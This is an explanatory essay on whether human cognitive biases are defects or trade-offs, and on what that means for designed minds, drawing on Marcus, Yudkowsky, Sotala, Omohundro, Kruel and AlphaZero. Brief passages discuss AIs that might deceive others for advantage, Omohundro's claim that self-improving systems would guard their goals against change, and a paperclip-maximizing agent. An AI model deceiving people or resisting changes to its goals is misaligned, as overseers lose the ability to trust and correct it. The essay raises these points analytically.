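# Human Cognitive Flaws as Bugs or Trade-offs, and What Follows for Designed Minds

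## What the question asks

People make predictable errors in reasoning. They treat a positive test for a rare illness as near proof of the illness, expect black on a roulette wheel after a run of red, and keep paying for a failing project because they have already paid so much. Psychologists call such errors cognitive biases, and both experts and beginners make them.

People disagree about what these errors imply about minds in general. One view is that they are defects of an evolved brain, which anyone building a mind from scratch could leave out. Another is that they may partly result from trade-offs that let a mind learn, save effort and keep its aims. Alexander Kruel proposed this second view in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), a post on the web forum LessWrong. A more cautious view is that each error must be examined separately. Here, *flaw*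 means a bias or other reasoning error, without assuming that any of these views is correct.

### A bias needs a standard

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or accuracy. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy every morning is biased, whereas random variation in its readings is noise. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias* that a coin is biased only by comparison with a fair coin, and a referee only against a norm of impartiality. He also distinguishes the innocuous sense of the word, which applies to the coin, from the pejorative sense people use to accuse one another. The innocuous sense is more useful for comparing minds because it leaves open whether anyone would be better off without the bias.

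Take a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case, and it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A randomly chosen person tests positive. How likely is it that this person has the disease? Among 1,000 people there is one true case, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people test positive too, so only about 1 positive result in 51 belongs to a sick person. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

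$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{1\times 0.001}{1\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.999}\approx 0.02$$

Many people answer 95%. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues put a version of the question to 60 students, residents and attending physicians at Harvard. *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (NEJM CardioExchange, 2011) reports that 11 of them gave the right answer and 27 said 95%. When Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues returned to the question in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), 14 of 61 respondents got it right and 27 again said 95%. Seniority did not help, as only six of the 25 attending physicians answered correctly, according to *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* in Science News. The 1978 wording did not say how many true cases the test detects, but 95% would be wrong in any case, because a test that missed some cases would push the correct figure below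 2%.

The 95% is the share of healthy people who test negative, not the chance that a positive result is right, which also depends on how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this omission base-rate neglect, where the base rate is how common the disease is among the people tested. The same departure from probability theory leads to a much smaller error when the disease is more common in that group. Doctors usually test people with symptoms, who are more likely to have the disease than strangers picked at random. If 1 in 10 of the people tested had the disease, a positive result on the same test would be about 69% likely to be right, so a guess of 95% would still be too high but much closer.

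Base-rate neglect was one of the central findings of the research programme that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they traced many errors to three heuristics, or mental shortcuts. People judge how probable something is by how well it resembles a type (representativeness), judge how frequent it is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and estimate a quantity by adjusting too little from an initial number (anchoring).

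In one of their experiments, subjects read short personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. Some subjects were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher in the first condition, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Both estimated a 50% chance even when a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession. When subjects had no sketch, they correctly put the chance of an engineer at 70% and 30%, so they knew how to use a base rate but ignored it when given even an uninformative description.

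None of this settles whether the shortcuts are defects. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called them "highly economical and usually effective". In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall that the word "heuristic" had a better reputation in computing. No computer can find the optimal sequence of moves in chess, so engineers used heuristics to make machines clever. The word was not used to explain why people aren't clever until the 1970s.

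People can disagree about which standard to use. One candidate is coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities fit together, but Tversky and Kahneman thought it too weak. A gambler who raises the chance of tails after every head can be coherent, even though his probabilities conflict with his own belief that coins have no memory. For machines, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, find no single definition of rationality that serves every purpose. They add that language models, neural networks trained to predict text, can look irrational because people judge them by measures other than the goals of their training. Anyone who claims that a person or a machine is biased therefore has to specify the standard they are using.

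### Bugs and trade-offs

Once the standard is fixed, a flaw is a *bug* if some buildable system could lack it without being worse in any other way that matters. It is a *trade-off* if every buildable system with less of the flaw is worse in some other way that matters. Both definitions compare the flawed system with a set of alternatives, regardless of how the flaw arose.

In symbols, let $B$ be the set of buildable systems and $x$ the system under discussion. Let $f(y)$ be the amount of the flaw in a system $y$, and let $p_1(y),\dots,p_n(y)$ be its scores on the other properties that matter, with higher scores better. Then:

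- The flaw in $x$ is a bug if some $y$ in $B$ has $f(y)=0$ and $p_i(y)\ge p_i(x)$ for every $i$.
- The flaw in $x$ is a trade-off if every $y$ in $B$ with $f(y)<f(x)$ has $p_i(y)<p_i(x)$ for at least one $i$.

A flaw can be partly a bug and partly a trade-off. For example, engineers might be able to halve a bias without losing anything, but not remove the rest without some loss. The first half would then be a bug, and the rest would be a trade-off.

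Whether a flaw counts as a bug or a trade-off depends on $B$ and on the list of properties. Adding systems to $B$ can turn a trade-off into a bug, because one of the added systems may do better, but it can never turn a bug into a trade-off. Adding properties to the list can turn a bug into a trade-off, because an alternative that seemed to have no drawbacks may do worse on one of the new properties. Someone determined to defend a flaw can therefore keep adding properties until every alternative does worse on at least one, while a determined critic can imagine machines that nobody knows how to build. An argument on either side is worth little until its author has stated which systems count as buildable and which properties matter.

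This is also why the same flaw can be a trade-off for a brain and a bug for a machine. Suppose no brain could do the disease-test sum in two seconds during a ward round without taking attention away from something more urgent. Ignoring the base rate would then be a trade-off for brains, but it would still be a bug for a cheap computer, which can do the sum in far less time using almost none of its capacity.

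Energy is a less hypothetical example. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, a survey of conflicts between desirable properties in natural and artificial systems, report that a junction between nerve cells can pass on information more accurately by using larger currents, which use more energy. The junctions in visual pathways seem to be tuned to maximize information per unit of energy, and carry less information than they could. That makes sense for an animal that has to find its own food. The human brain uses about 20% of an adult's resting energy and up to 65% of a child's. If energy efficiency is left off the list of desirable properties because a machine plugs into the wall, the noise in those junctions is much harder to justify.

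Two cautions follow from the same survey. First, some apparent trade-offs come from poor design, and engineers can sometimes rearrange the same components into a sturdier system without using more resources. Second, a person can be both faster and more accurate than her neighbour even though speed and accuracy trade off. She may process more information per second, but she too will make more mistakes when she hurries. A fair comparison therefore has to hold resources equal or include them among the properties compared. Computer scientists call a system *boundedly optimal* if, in the definition that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite, it achieves at least as much expected benefit as any other system with the same computational resources. Such a system can still make errors.

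### Plasticity, efficiency and goal-stability

Kruel's suggestion names three properties that might stand on the other side of the bargain.

*Plasticity* is a learning system's capacity to change in response to new experience. A British visitor to France needs it to start looking left before stepping off the kerb. *Stability* is the capacity to keep what the system has already learned, which she needs in order to return to her old habit at home. The two can conflict. In a 2006 study by Maguire and colleagues that Del Giudice and Crespi describe, London taxi drivers, who learn an intricate map of the city, were worse at learning new spatial information than bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. The comparison suggests that expertise can make new learning harder, but it does not show that this would be true of every possible learner.

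*Efficiency* means doing a task with little time, energy, computation or data. A shopper who takes her usual brand of coffee without reading forty labels is efficient. She will sometimes miss a better or cheaper brand, but the time she saves is usually worth more than what she misses.

*Goal-stability* means keeping the same aims while beliefs and skills change. Suppose a man who runs to stay healthy learns that running is ruining his knees, and takes up swimming instead. He has changed a belief and a habit but kept his aim. If he had kept running because he had already bought the shoes, that would be attachment to a plan, which is easy to confuse with goal-stability but much harder to defend. The line between the two is not always clear in practice. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review the human tendency to persist with a chosen goal. This persistence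 often looks irrational, but they propose that it may save mental resources, protect decisions from interference and keep motivation going when no reward is in reach.

### Origin, persistence and design

It is easy to confuse three questions about a flaw: why people have it, why it is hard to change, and whether a designed mind would share it. A *designed mind* is an artificial system built for general reasoning, whether programmed or trained. Eyesight shows that the answers can differ. Each human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. This gap is a result of how eyes evolved, and nobody can train it away, but a camera doesn't have one. In dim light, however, a camera faces the same trade-off as anything else that gathers light: a longer exposure blurs whatever moves, and a shorter one gives a grainier picture. Nobody could have worked out from the history of the eye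 alone which of its limits a camera would share.

Why people have a flaw is a question about the past, and for inherited traits much of the answer is natural selection. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, without anyone weighing the options. Del Giudice and Crespi give the example of bacteria that reach sugar by alternating straight swimming with random tumbling, although they contain no representation of the sugar or even of the direction in which they are moving. Calling a human bias a "deliberate" trade-off can therefore mean at most that selection favoured the brains that had it. Selection could act only on variants that actually arose, and it favoured those that left more descendants, whether or not they held true beliefs. A bias that selection favoured may therefore still be a bug by the standard of what engineers can build. The LessWrong post *Are Cognitive Biases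 Design Flaws?* overlooks this possibility when it argues that people's biases are not design flaws because evolution has fitted people to their environment.

The reasons a flaw is hard to change need not be the reasons it arose. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people rarely notice their misjudged probabilities because they keep no tally. Someone would have to collect every prediction he had made with 90% confidence to discover that only half of them came true. On that account, the bias persists because people lack feedback, and the brain need not depend on it for anything. Other flaws may be reduced by rewording the question. In an experiment that NEJM CardioExchange describes, Cosmides and Tooby gave the disease problem to Stanford undergraduates, and 3 of 25 solved it. When they reworded it in whole numbers of people ("50 of them test positive"), 19 of 25 did. They and others take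 this as a sign that the mind evolved to handle counts rather than percentages. The new wording also stated that the test detects every case, which the original had left out, so the switch to whole numbers may not explain all of the improvement. Either way, rewording the question improved the answers without any change to the students' brains.

Whether a designed mind would share a flaw depends on what is buildable and on how its makers build it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that systems that learn from human data can pick up human biases, while systems that follow hand-written rules inherit their writers' mistakes. So if a machine neglects base rates, it may only be copying us, and its failure would be weak evidence that the neglect is a trade-off. A machine that never neglects them would be better evidence that the neglect is a bug, provided someone had checked what else the machine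 does worse.

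## The view that flaws are defects a designed mind could leave out

The psychologist Gary Marcus defends this view in his book *Kluge* (2008). A kluge is a clumsy solution that works surprisingly well, and Marcus thinks the human mind is one. He compares it to the human spine, which suits an animal that walks on four legs but has to support one that walks on two. On this view, poor reasoning and back trouble have much the same cause, and an engineer starting from scratch could avoid both.

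### Building on what is already there

Marcus's argument begins with a limit on natural selection. Each change has to work in an existing animal, and it spreads only if it helps at once. Jason Collins (2026), in *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a critical review of the book, compares evolution to climbing a mountain. Every change that spreads is a step uphill, so a species can reach the top of its hill. To reach any higher peak nearby, it would first have to cross a valley, where its members would be worse off than they are now.

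In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a theory of how to build a general AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) describes the same obstacle in genetic terms. He argues that selection can easily produce a thousand separate improvements but has difficulty producing two changes that are harmful separately and beneficial together. If two such mutations each turn up independently in 1 animal in 1,000, then about 999 of every 1,000 animals with the first mutation lack the second and are worse off. Both mutations will therefore probably die out before the combination can spread, whereas an engineer could make both changes at once.

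Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" of DNA to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so some words are redundant. Reassigning a redundant word to a new amino acid would let cells make new kinds of protein. But it would also change the protein encoded by every existing gene that contains the word, which would be disastrous for any complex organism. He writes that "evolution never refactors its code," using the programmers' term for reorganizing a program without changing what it does.

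Marcus's main example is memory. A computer stores each item at an address and goes straight there to retrieve it, a system Marcus calls "postal-code memory". People retrieve memories by context instead, using cues such as where they are and what they were just thinking about. A man who goes upstairs for the scissors may forget what he came for, then remember when he returns to the kitchen, because the kitchen provides the cue he lacked upstairs. Marcus thinks people would have been much better off with postal-code memory, but that "evolution never discovered the right part of the mountain range".

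If he is right, poor memory could cause poor judgement too. People who use the availability heuristic depend on whichever examples the context brings to mind. Someone who could go through every relevant memory in order could count the examples instead.

Deliberate reasoning also arrived late. Yudkowsky estimates that modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is long enough for selection to adjust existing tendencies but hardly long enough to build complex new machinery. Most of the brain evolved before anyone could reason deliberately and has had little time to adapt to that ability. Marcus makes a similar point at the end of most of his chapters, where he describes a newer deliberative system bolted onto an older reflexive one.

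Yudkowsky lists freedom from "evolutionary misoptimizations" among the probable advantages of minds in general over human minds. These misoptimizations are features that helped our ancestors reproduce but now conflict with what people say they want. He suggests that if people could edit their own source code, they would make themselves enjoy the treadmill and feel less bored when doing their taxes.

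### Why an AI would not flatter itself

Yudkowsky thinks one flaw on this list, self-serving belief, evolved because it worked. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he imagines four equally competent hunter-gatherers who want to become chief. The first admits that he wants the perks, so nobody has any reason to support him. The second truthfully says that she wants to serve the tribe and would do about as well as anyone else, which gives people little reason to prefer her. The third wants the perks but claims that she would be the best chief, and she is at a disadvantage because people have evolved to detect lies. The fourth sincerely wants to serve the tribe and wrongly believes that he would do far better than his rivals, so he can make the biggest promises without lying.

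A mutation that produced this kind of honest mistake would therefore spread among people who judged themselves accurately, but only if they competed and cooperated, could lie or tell the truth, and had something like a face, which reveals what they believe and is hard to fake. AI builders do not need to recreate these conditions, and Yudkowsky thinks doing so on purpose would be extremely reckless. Without them, he argues, an AI would be as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of "an arbitrarily selected tadpole in some puddle" as in its own favour. He concedes that a malfunction is more likely to involve some part of the AI's own mind than a tadpole, but sees no reason why that kind of malfunction would be more likely to persist.

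Self-deception provides the best argument for calling a human bias a bug, because we can identify what the bias was for. It helped people boast convincingly when they could not hide what they believed. A machine that doesn't reveal its beliefs through facial expressions gains nothing from self-deception, so its makers could leave out the bias without making the machine worse at anything it needs to do.

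The machine would not necessarily be honest. In an online exchange about Yudkowsky's argument, Phil Goetz asks whether AIs might find themselves in situations where game theory favours corrupt behaviour. If so, he says, it would not matter whether the behaviour came from accumulated mutations or from a millisecond of reasoning. This is a serious worry about how an AI might act, but it does not refute the claim about belief. A machine that deceives others because it has accurately worked out that deception benefits it may be much worse to deal with, but it does not have the chief's bias.

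Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for a mind built from scratch than for one that learns from people. He writes that complex adaptations "don't materialize in source code", and he also considers AIs that programmers breed by artificial selection. But a system that picks up biases from human data could learn to overrate itself by imitation, even if nothing in its history rewarded this for the reason he gives.

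### Sotala's three groups of biases

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) extends the case from self-serving belief to human bias generally. Sotala defines a digital mind as any mind that runs on a computer. It could be an upload, which is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human mind, or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which engineers might build on quite different principles. An upload would start with all the biases of the person it copied and would have to edit them out, while an AGI might never have them.

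Sotala begins with biases that come from limited computation or from assumptions that no longer hold. When people are asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. This shortcut often works, but it ignores any reason why growth might stop, which people can take into account only with deliberate effort. A digital mind might rewrite the shortcut, or treat its answer as provisional until it had checked further. As evidence that limited computation causes some human errors, Sotala cites a finding that more intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias.

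Sotala accepts that some of these shortcuts may do "the best possible job given human computational resources". But a computer can have more resources than a brain and can keep adding more, so he thinks a digital mind could replace many of these shortcuts with something better. This is plausible for problems that the extra computation is enough to solve. For harder problems, the machine will need shortcuts of its own, and he does not show that those will be free of bias.

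Sotala then turns to people's habit of treating all minds as human. Barrett and Keil (1996) found that people thought about non-human minds such as God as if they were human, even when told not to. Sotala attributes this to evolution, because our ancestors' success depended heavily on cooperating with other people and avoiding exploitation by them. Since beliefs and motives can't be seen directly, people probably evolved specialized ways of inferring them from subtle cues, and they apply these automatically to anything that seems to have a mind. People even misjudge minds very like their own. When calm, they often overestimate how much self-control they will have when angry or aroused.

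In Sotala's account, an AGI might not assume that every mind is human, but it might also start without an efficient way to predict humans. An upload that had edited itself heavily could misread ordinary people just as they misread it. Sotala expects both sides to learn about each other, and thinks humans may be at a disadvantage mainly because a mind that can easily change itself may change faster than people can keep up. This advantage would come from speed, and the digital mind could still make the same sort of error.

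The last group is socially motivated belief. Like Yudkowsky, Sotala draws on the idea that people evolved to hold socially useful beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. He also raises the more troubling possibility that people hardly test their beliefs at all, and mostly look for respectable reasons to support their first emotional reaction. If human reasoning is strongly biased in this way, he writes, a mind without the bias could be "immensely more effective at reaching the correct theories".

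Sotala says that overcoming biases, like several other advantages he describes, depends to some degree on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. They may not be. He cites Loosemore's argument that the behaviour of a whole mind may not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of its parts, in which case nobody could find the line of code responsible for overconfidence and delete it. He also leaves open whether general intelligence has a compact theory, like relativity, or consists of many separate tricks. If it consists of separate tricks, improving a mind could be slow and difficult.

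A digital mind might still improve itself by trial and error. It could make thousands of copies, alter each one differently, test them over a long period and delete those that had not improved. But some harmful effects might not show up in the tests, and a mind that edits its own motivation could become worse at pursuing its original goals.

The condition matters most for an upload, which has to remove biases that are already there. Engineers who wrote an AGI by hand might avoid the problem by leaving biases out from the start. Engineers who train a neural network choose the data and training method but do not write each step of its reasoning. If the network turns out to be overconfident, they face much the same difficulty as the upload.

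### Would a machine repair itself?

Steve Omohundro argues that a self-improving system has an incentive to remove its own irrationalities, even if no one asks it to, because they waste resources it could use to pursue its goals. He made this argument in a 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she starts in Chicago and will pay $10 for each move to a city she prefers. She pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and ends up where she began with $30 less. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, but no numbers could describe her preferences, since they would have to satisfy

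$$U(\text{Memphis})>U(\text{New York})>U(\text{Chicago})>U(\text{Memphis})$$

Omohundro relies on a result from economics called the expected utility theorem. In his account, an agent can avoid losses of this kind only if it behaves as though it were choosing the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes and the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Competitors in markets and in nature punish agents that fall short of this, but they put pressure only on weaknesses that they are currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect its own design could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. It would therefore tend to become more rational than either evolution or the market would make it. In the paper behind the talk, *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives"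 because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He also expects these systems to protect their goals from change, which is a separate claim.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post that examines Omohundro's prediction, objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. The theorem describes what happens to an agent with circular preferences, but the agent will correct them only if it notices the loss, can find the cause and has a way to fix it. Omohundro points to the $8 billion that people spend each year on self-improvement as a sign of how strong the urge to improve is. The post replies that some humans have no desire to improve themselves, and that this counts against his argument.

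Omohundro also limits his claim by saying that the machine will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Suppose a chess program makes one inconsistent choice in a million games, and the only way to prevent it is a check that halves the program's speed. The program would win more games by keeping the flaw. So his argument implies that a self-improving machine would remove the flaws that do more harm than repairing them would, which is much easier to believe than that it would remove them all.

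Omohundro counts an agent as irrational if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. An agent could avoid such losses and still be badly wrong about the world, like the coherent gambler who expects tails after a run of heads. To avoid his mistake, a self-improving machine would need good evidence and sensible starting assumptions as well as consistency.

### From error to bad design

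Collins accepts that evolution leaves awkward structures behind, but complains that Marcus moves too quickly from finding an error to calling it a kluge, or clumsy workaround. An apparent flaw could also be an adaptation to a recurring problem, a trade-off in which improving one feature makes another worse, or a once useful strategy that fails in a modern environment. For example, men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest looks like a kluge to Marcus, but it could be an adaptation if men who missed real opportunities left fewer children than men who embarrassed themselves by overestimating interest.

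Collins also finds that Marcus rarely shows the evolutionary path that supposedly led to a flaw. The book mentions older and newer parts of the brain, but gives little evidence that the way they fit together causes the behaviour it describes. Several experiments Marcus cites have since failed to replicate, which weakens their value as evidence of bad design. In one of them, people supposedly walked more slowly after reading words about old age.

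These criticisms weaken Marcus's history of the mind more than his hopes for machines. Yudkowsky treats self-serving belief as an adaptation, but a designed mind could still do without it. Designers might just as easily leave out a strategy that suited the savannah but fails in a city. Of Collins's alternatives, only the trade-off gives a direct reason to expect the flaw in a machine, and only if the machine faces the same trade-off.

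The flaws in human memory may reflect a trade-off. Collins asks how much space a perfect memory would need, what resources that space would require and how long the memory would take to search. An address is useful only to someone who already knows which item she wants. A woman who recognizes a tune and wants to know where she heard it has no address to look up, so retrieval by context may serve her better. Marcus therefore needs to compare whole memory systems, including the time and resources needed to search them. But this doesn't show that a machine must forget things the way people do, because computers can also search by content.

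Collins's best evidence is an experiment that Jeffrey Elman published in 1993. Elman tried to teach a neural network grammatical relationships, but with an extensive memory it failed to learn the basic ones. He then restricted the network's memory so that it forgot everything after a few words. This version learned simple rules, and as Elman gradually extended its memory, it learned more than the unrestricted network had, apparently because forgetting had helped it find the patterns.

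But Elman could extend his network's memory after the early stage of training, when a short memory was useful. The experiment suggests that a limited memory can help a beginner, which might explain something about young children. It gives much less support to the idea that an adult or a finished machine is better off with a limited memory.

Yudkowsky himself warned against being too confident about what can be left out of the human design. A feature of the mind isn't necessarily adaptive just because it exists, he wrote in 2002, but in practice the people who look for a function usually turn out to be right. He cites evidence from brain damage that the brain's machinery for recognizing faces may also help people acquire very fine visual expertise of other kinds, so an engineer who left it out of an AI because it seemed unnecessary might lose more than a memory for faces. The warning is still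 a good one, although in *My Naturalistic Awakening* Yudkowsky later looked back on this period as one of folly, when he thought he opposed human-like AI but was still taking inspiration from the brain.

Marcus still has a low opinion of the human mind, which he calls "pretty flawed" in a newsletter post written since language models became widespread. He says there that AI should not try to replicate it in every detail, and he lists shaky memory, weak self-control, confirmation bias and anchoring among the weaknesses that machines could eventually avoid. He expects humans to build machines that reason more reliably than they do and help people overcome their biases, and says that machines already reason more reliably in limited circumstances.

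He does not think that removing human weaknesses is enough. He argues that a machine cannot reason reliably unless it can maintain a model of the world, however much memory or computing power it has, and when he wrote the post he thought AI was still poor at this. He describes humans and machines as "differently abled". A calculator is excellent at arithmetic but does almost no pattern matching, while language models are great at some kinds of pattern matching and, in his view, lousy at arithmetic. He proposes getting different kinds of algorithm to work well together. A calculator lacks a particular human weakness, but it also cannot do most of what people do, so it is not evidence that the weakness is a bug.

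## The view that flaws are the price of a general mind

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel compares people with expert systems, programs that do a specialist's work in one narrow field. He grants that these programs beat people in those fields, but suggests that people do each task less well because they can do so many.

He agrees that evolution is limited because each step has to improve the animal, and that artificial minds could therefore do things that no evolved mind could. But he doubts that their advantage would be very large.

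### Kruel's argument

Put in order, his reasoning has five steps:

1. A system with a single ability can settle into the best arrangement for that ability.
2. A system with general intelligence cannot settle into the best arrangement for every task at once.
3. Noise and distraction help a mind discover things that no plan would have led it to look for.
4. A general mind therefore does each task less efficiently than a specialized system could.
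5. Human bias and irrationality "might partly be a trade off" between plasticity, efficiency and goal-stability.

Kruel argues mainly for step 3. He says that many discoveries came from people who were not trying to maximize anything, and that even Einstein was lucky to live when earlier discoveries had prepared the way. A noisy, patchwork brain pursues ideas that the evidence doesn't point to, and sometimes discovers something as a result. But he names no discovery that a more orderly thinker would have missed.

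He merely asserts steps 1 and 2. He borrows the idea of equilibrium from physics and says that an expert system reaches the equilibrium for its one ability, while general intelligence requires a system that has not fully settled. He does not explain what this equilibrium would be in a brain or a program, or why a general system could not keep several well-adjusted parts and switch between them. He reasonably points out that good expert systems might not combine efficiently into a single agent, but he does not show that they can't.

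Kruel mentions goal-stability only in the conclusion and gives no argument for including it in the trade-off. Nothing before the conclusion concerns keeping the same aims, and his later discussion of AI goals is about whether a machine with a simple task would know when to stop.

The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 5. Nearly half of the doctors who tried the disease problem gave the same wrong answer, 95%, whereas a noisy brain might be expected to guess too high about as often as too low.

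Noise can sometimes produce a consistent error. Suppose a man estimates how often his train is late by recalling past journeys, and he misremembers each one with probability $d$, either as late when it was punctual or the reverse. If a share $p$ of the trains were late, the share he remembers as late will on average be

$$p(1-d)+(1-p)d$$

If 2% of the trains were late and he misremembers one journey in ten, he will remember about 12% as late. He will also underestimate the frequency of things that nearly always happen. Kruel could explain some biases this way, but not the doctors' answer, because noise of this kind pulls estimates towards 50% and could not turn 2% into 95%.

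### Replies on LessWrong

A commenter on Kruel's post asked whether he was "privileging" his hypothesis, which on LessWrong means singling out one possibility for attention before there is evidence for it. The complaint is fair, because human biases could also come from poor design, a changed environment or a lack of feedback, and Kruel gives no reason to prefer a trade-off to these explanations. This is a reason to have low confidence in his suggestion, but not to think it false.

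The same reader raised a better objection by asking why a superintelligent AI could not also work out that noise helps discovery, as Kruel had, and experiment with it. A designed mind could generate random ideas when it needed something new and stop when it needed to be accurate, whereas a brain cannot temporarily turn off the noise in its nerve cells. The noise might therefore be a trade-off for the brain but a bug for the machine.

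Another reader rejected the idea that innovation is mostly luck, because there is more of it where there are more scientists, with more time and better connections. But more scientists would also have more lucky accidents, so this observation does not show whether innovation is mostly luck.

In the longest exchange on this subject, one commenter argued that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and usually preserves just enough of a trait to justify the energy it uses. Our ancestors only had to be clever enough to leave descendants, so the limits of their brains are little evidence of what engineers could build if they were aiming at intelligence. The commenter noted that engineers built the Saturn V rocket, while evolution never produced anything like it.

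An opponent replied that an AI would not usually aim for intelligence either. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would become only as intelligent as that goal required, since thinking uses resources that could go into paperclips. Animals seem to support this, because very few species have become highly intelligent. The opponent admitted that this was weak evidence, partly because brains and computers are made of such different materials.

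The argument about genes shows that we can't draw conclusions about all minds directly from human brains, but the paperclip example shows that a machine may face its own compromises. These will depend on how scarce computation is rather than how scarce food is, so they won't necessarily produce the same flaws.

### A program that learned chess from the rules

Kruel separately argued that a mind needs slow feedback from its environment to learn, and asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. One commenter suggested taking a program that could teach itself Pac-Man and having two copies play chess against each other. Another reported that an algorithm had now taught itself chess, "depending on how you interpret 'teach itself'".

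The best-known program to do it is AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe in detail. A neural network looks at a board position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The program then searches through promising continuations, which gives it a better set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It plays a whole game against itself in this way, notes the actual result, $z$, and adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce

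$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network gradually learns to predict the search's results without looking ahead, and its better predictions improve the next search.

AlphaZero began by playing at random. After four hours of training it was outperforming Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions by features chess experts had designed. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. With nearly the same settings, the algorithm also learned shogi, or Japanese chess, and beat a champion program by 90 games to 8, with two draws. It learned Go without exploiting the symmetry of the board, as its predecessor AlphaGo Zero had done, and won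 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of how programs learn games, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

This is evidence against a simple version of step 4, because a general method beat programs that relied on decades of specialized work. But only the method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Stockfish therefore lost to another specialist, which is compatible with steps 1 and 2. A direct test of step 2 would train one network on all three games and compare it with three specialists, keeping the total size and amount of training equal.

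AlphaZero was also not efficient in every sense. It considered about 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but the programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so we can't tell from the match which needed less computation. AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 specialized chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero could also use the rules to work out exactly what position each move would lead to. Nobody can practise running a company in this way, so Kruel's point about slow feedback still applies to many things that a general mind would have to learn.

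AlphaZero is also relevant to step 3. During training, the program added random noise to its move probabilities so that it would explore moves it might otherwise have ignored. It also chose its moves partly at random, favouring those its search had examined most often. In the matches, it played the most-examined move. The LessWrong commenter's objection suggests that a designed mind could similarly use randomness for discovery and turn it off when performing.

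The separation worked because it didn't matter how badly AlphaZero played while it was learning. But when a doctor learns on the job, each experiment with a new treatment is also a decision about a patient. A machine that has to learn while it works would face the same conflict between learning and doing the job well.

### Four properties of any working system

Del Giudice and Crespi offer a more careful version of the general view. They surveyed biology and engineering for properties that matter to anything with a function, and settled on four:

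- *Performance* is the ability to produce the intended result.
- *Efficiency* is the ability to do so with few resources, including time.
- *Robustness* is the ability to keep performing despite damage, noise and other disturbances.
- *Flexibility* is the ability to keep performing over a broad range of inputs, including new ones.

They do not claim that the list is complete or that the boundaries between its items are sharp. Robustness and flexibility are particularly easy to confuse. For example, one military system might identify aircraft by matching every picture to a fixed list of models, while another can add new models to its list. The flexible system might discover a secret aircraft, but it might also mistake a familiar one, photographed from an odd angle, for a new model.

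Any two of these properties can conflict:

| Properties in conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance and efficiency | People who hurry a decision make more mistakes. |
| Performance and robustness | Someone who always prepares for the worst misses good opportunities. |
| Performance and flexibility | An animal that eats many foods may judge each one less accurately than a specialist. |
| Efficiency and robustness | Spare parts protect a system from breakdown but take energy to build and run. |
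| Efficiency and flexibility | Habits are quick but hard to adjust when conditions change. |
| Robustness and flexibility | A memory that resists interference is harder to update. |

The bias-variance trade-off in statistics is a conflict between performance and robustness, and the stability-plasticity dilemma is a conflict between robustness and flexibility.

Del Giudice and Crespi say that these trade-offs apply to all natural or artificial systems that perform a function. Their best evidence for a limit on machines is a conflict between two kinds of robustness. A thermostat that reacts more strongly to changes in temperature is better at cancelling slow changes, such as those between day and night, but it also amplifies fast ones, such as those from another heater switching on and off every few minutes. For this kind of control, engineers can prove that every gain against slow disturbances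 brings an equal loss against fast ones. Most of the conflicts in the table have no such proof and rest on observation and models of particular systems.

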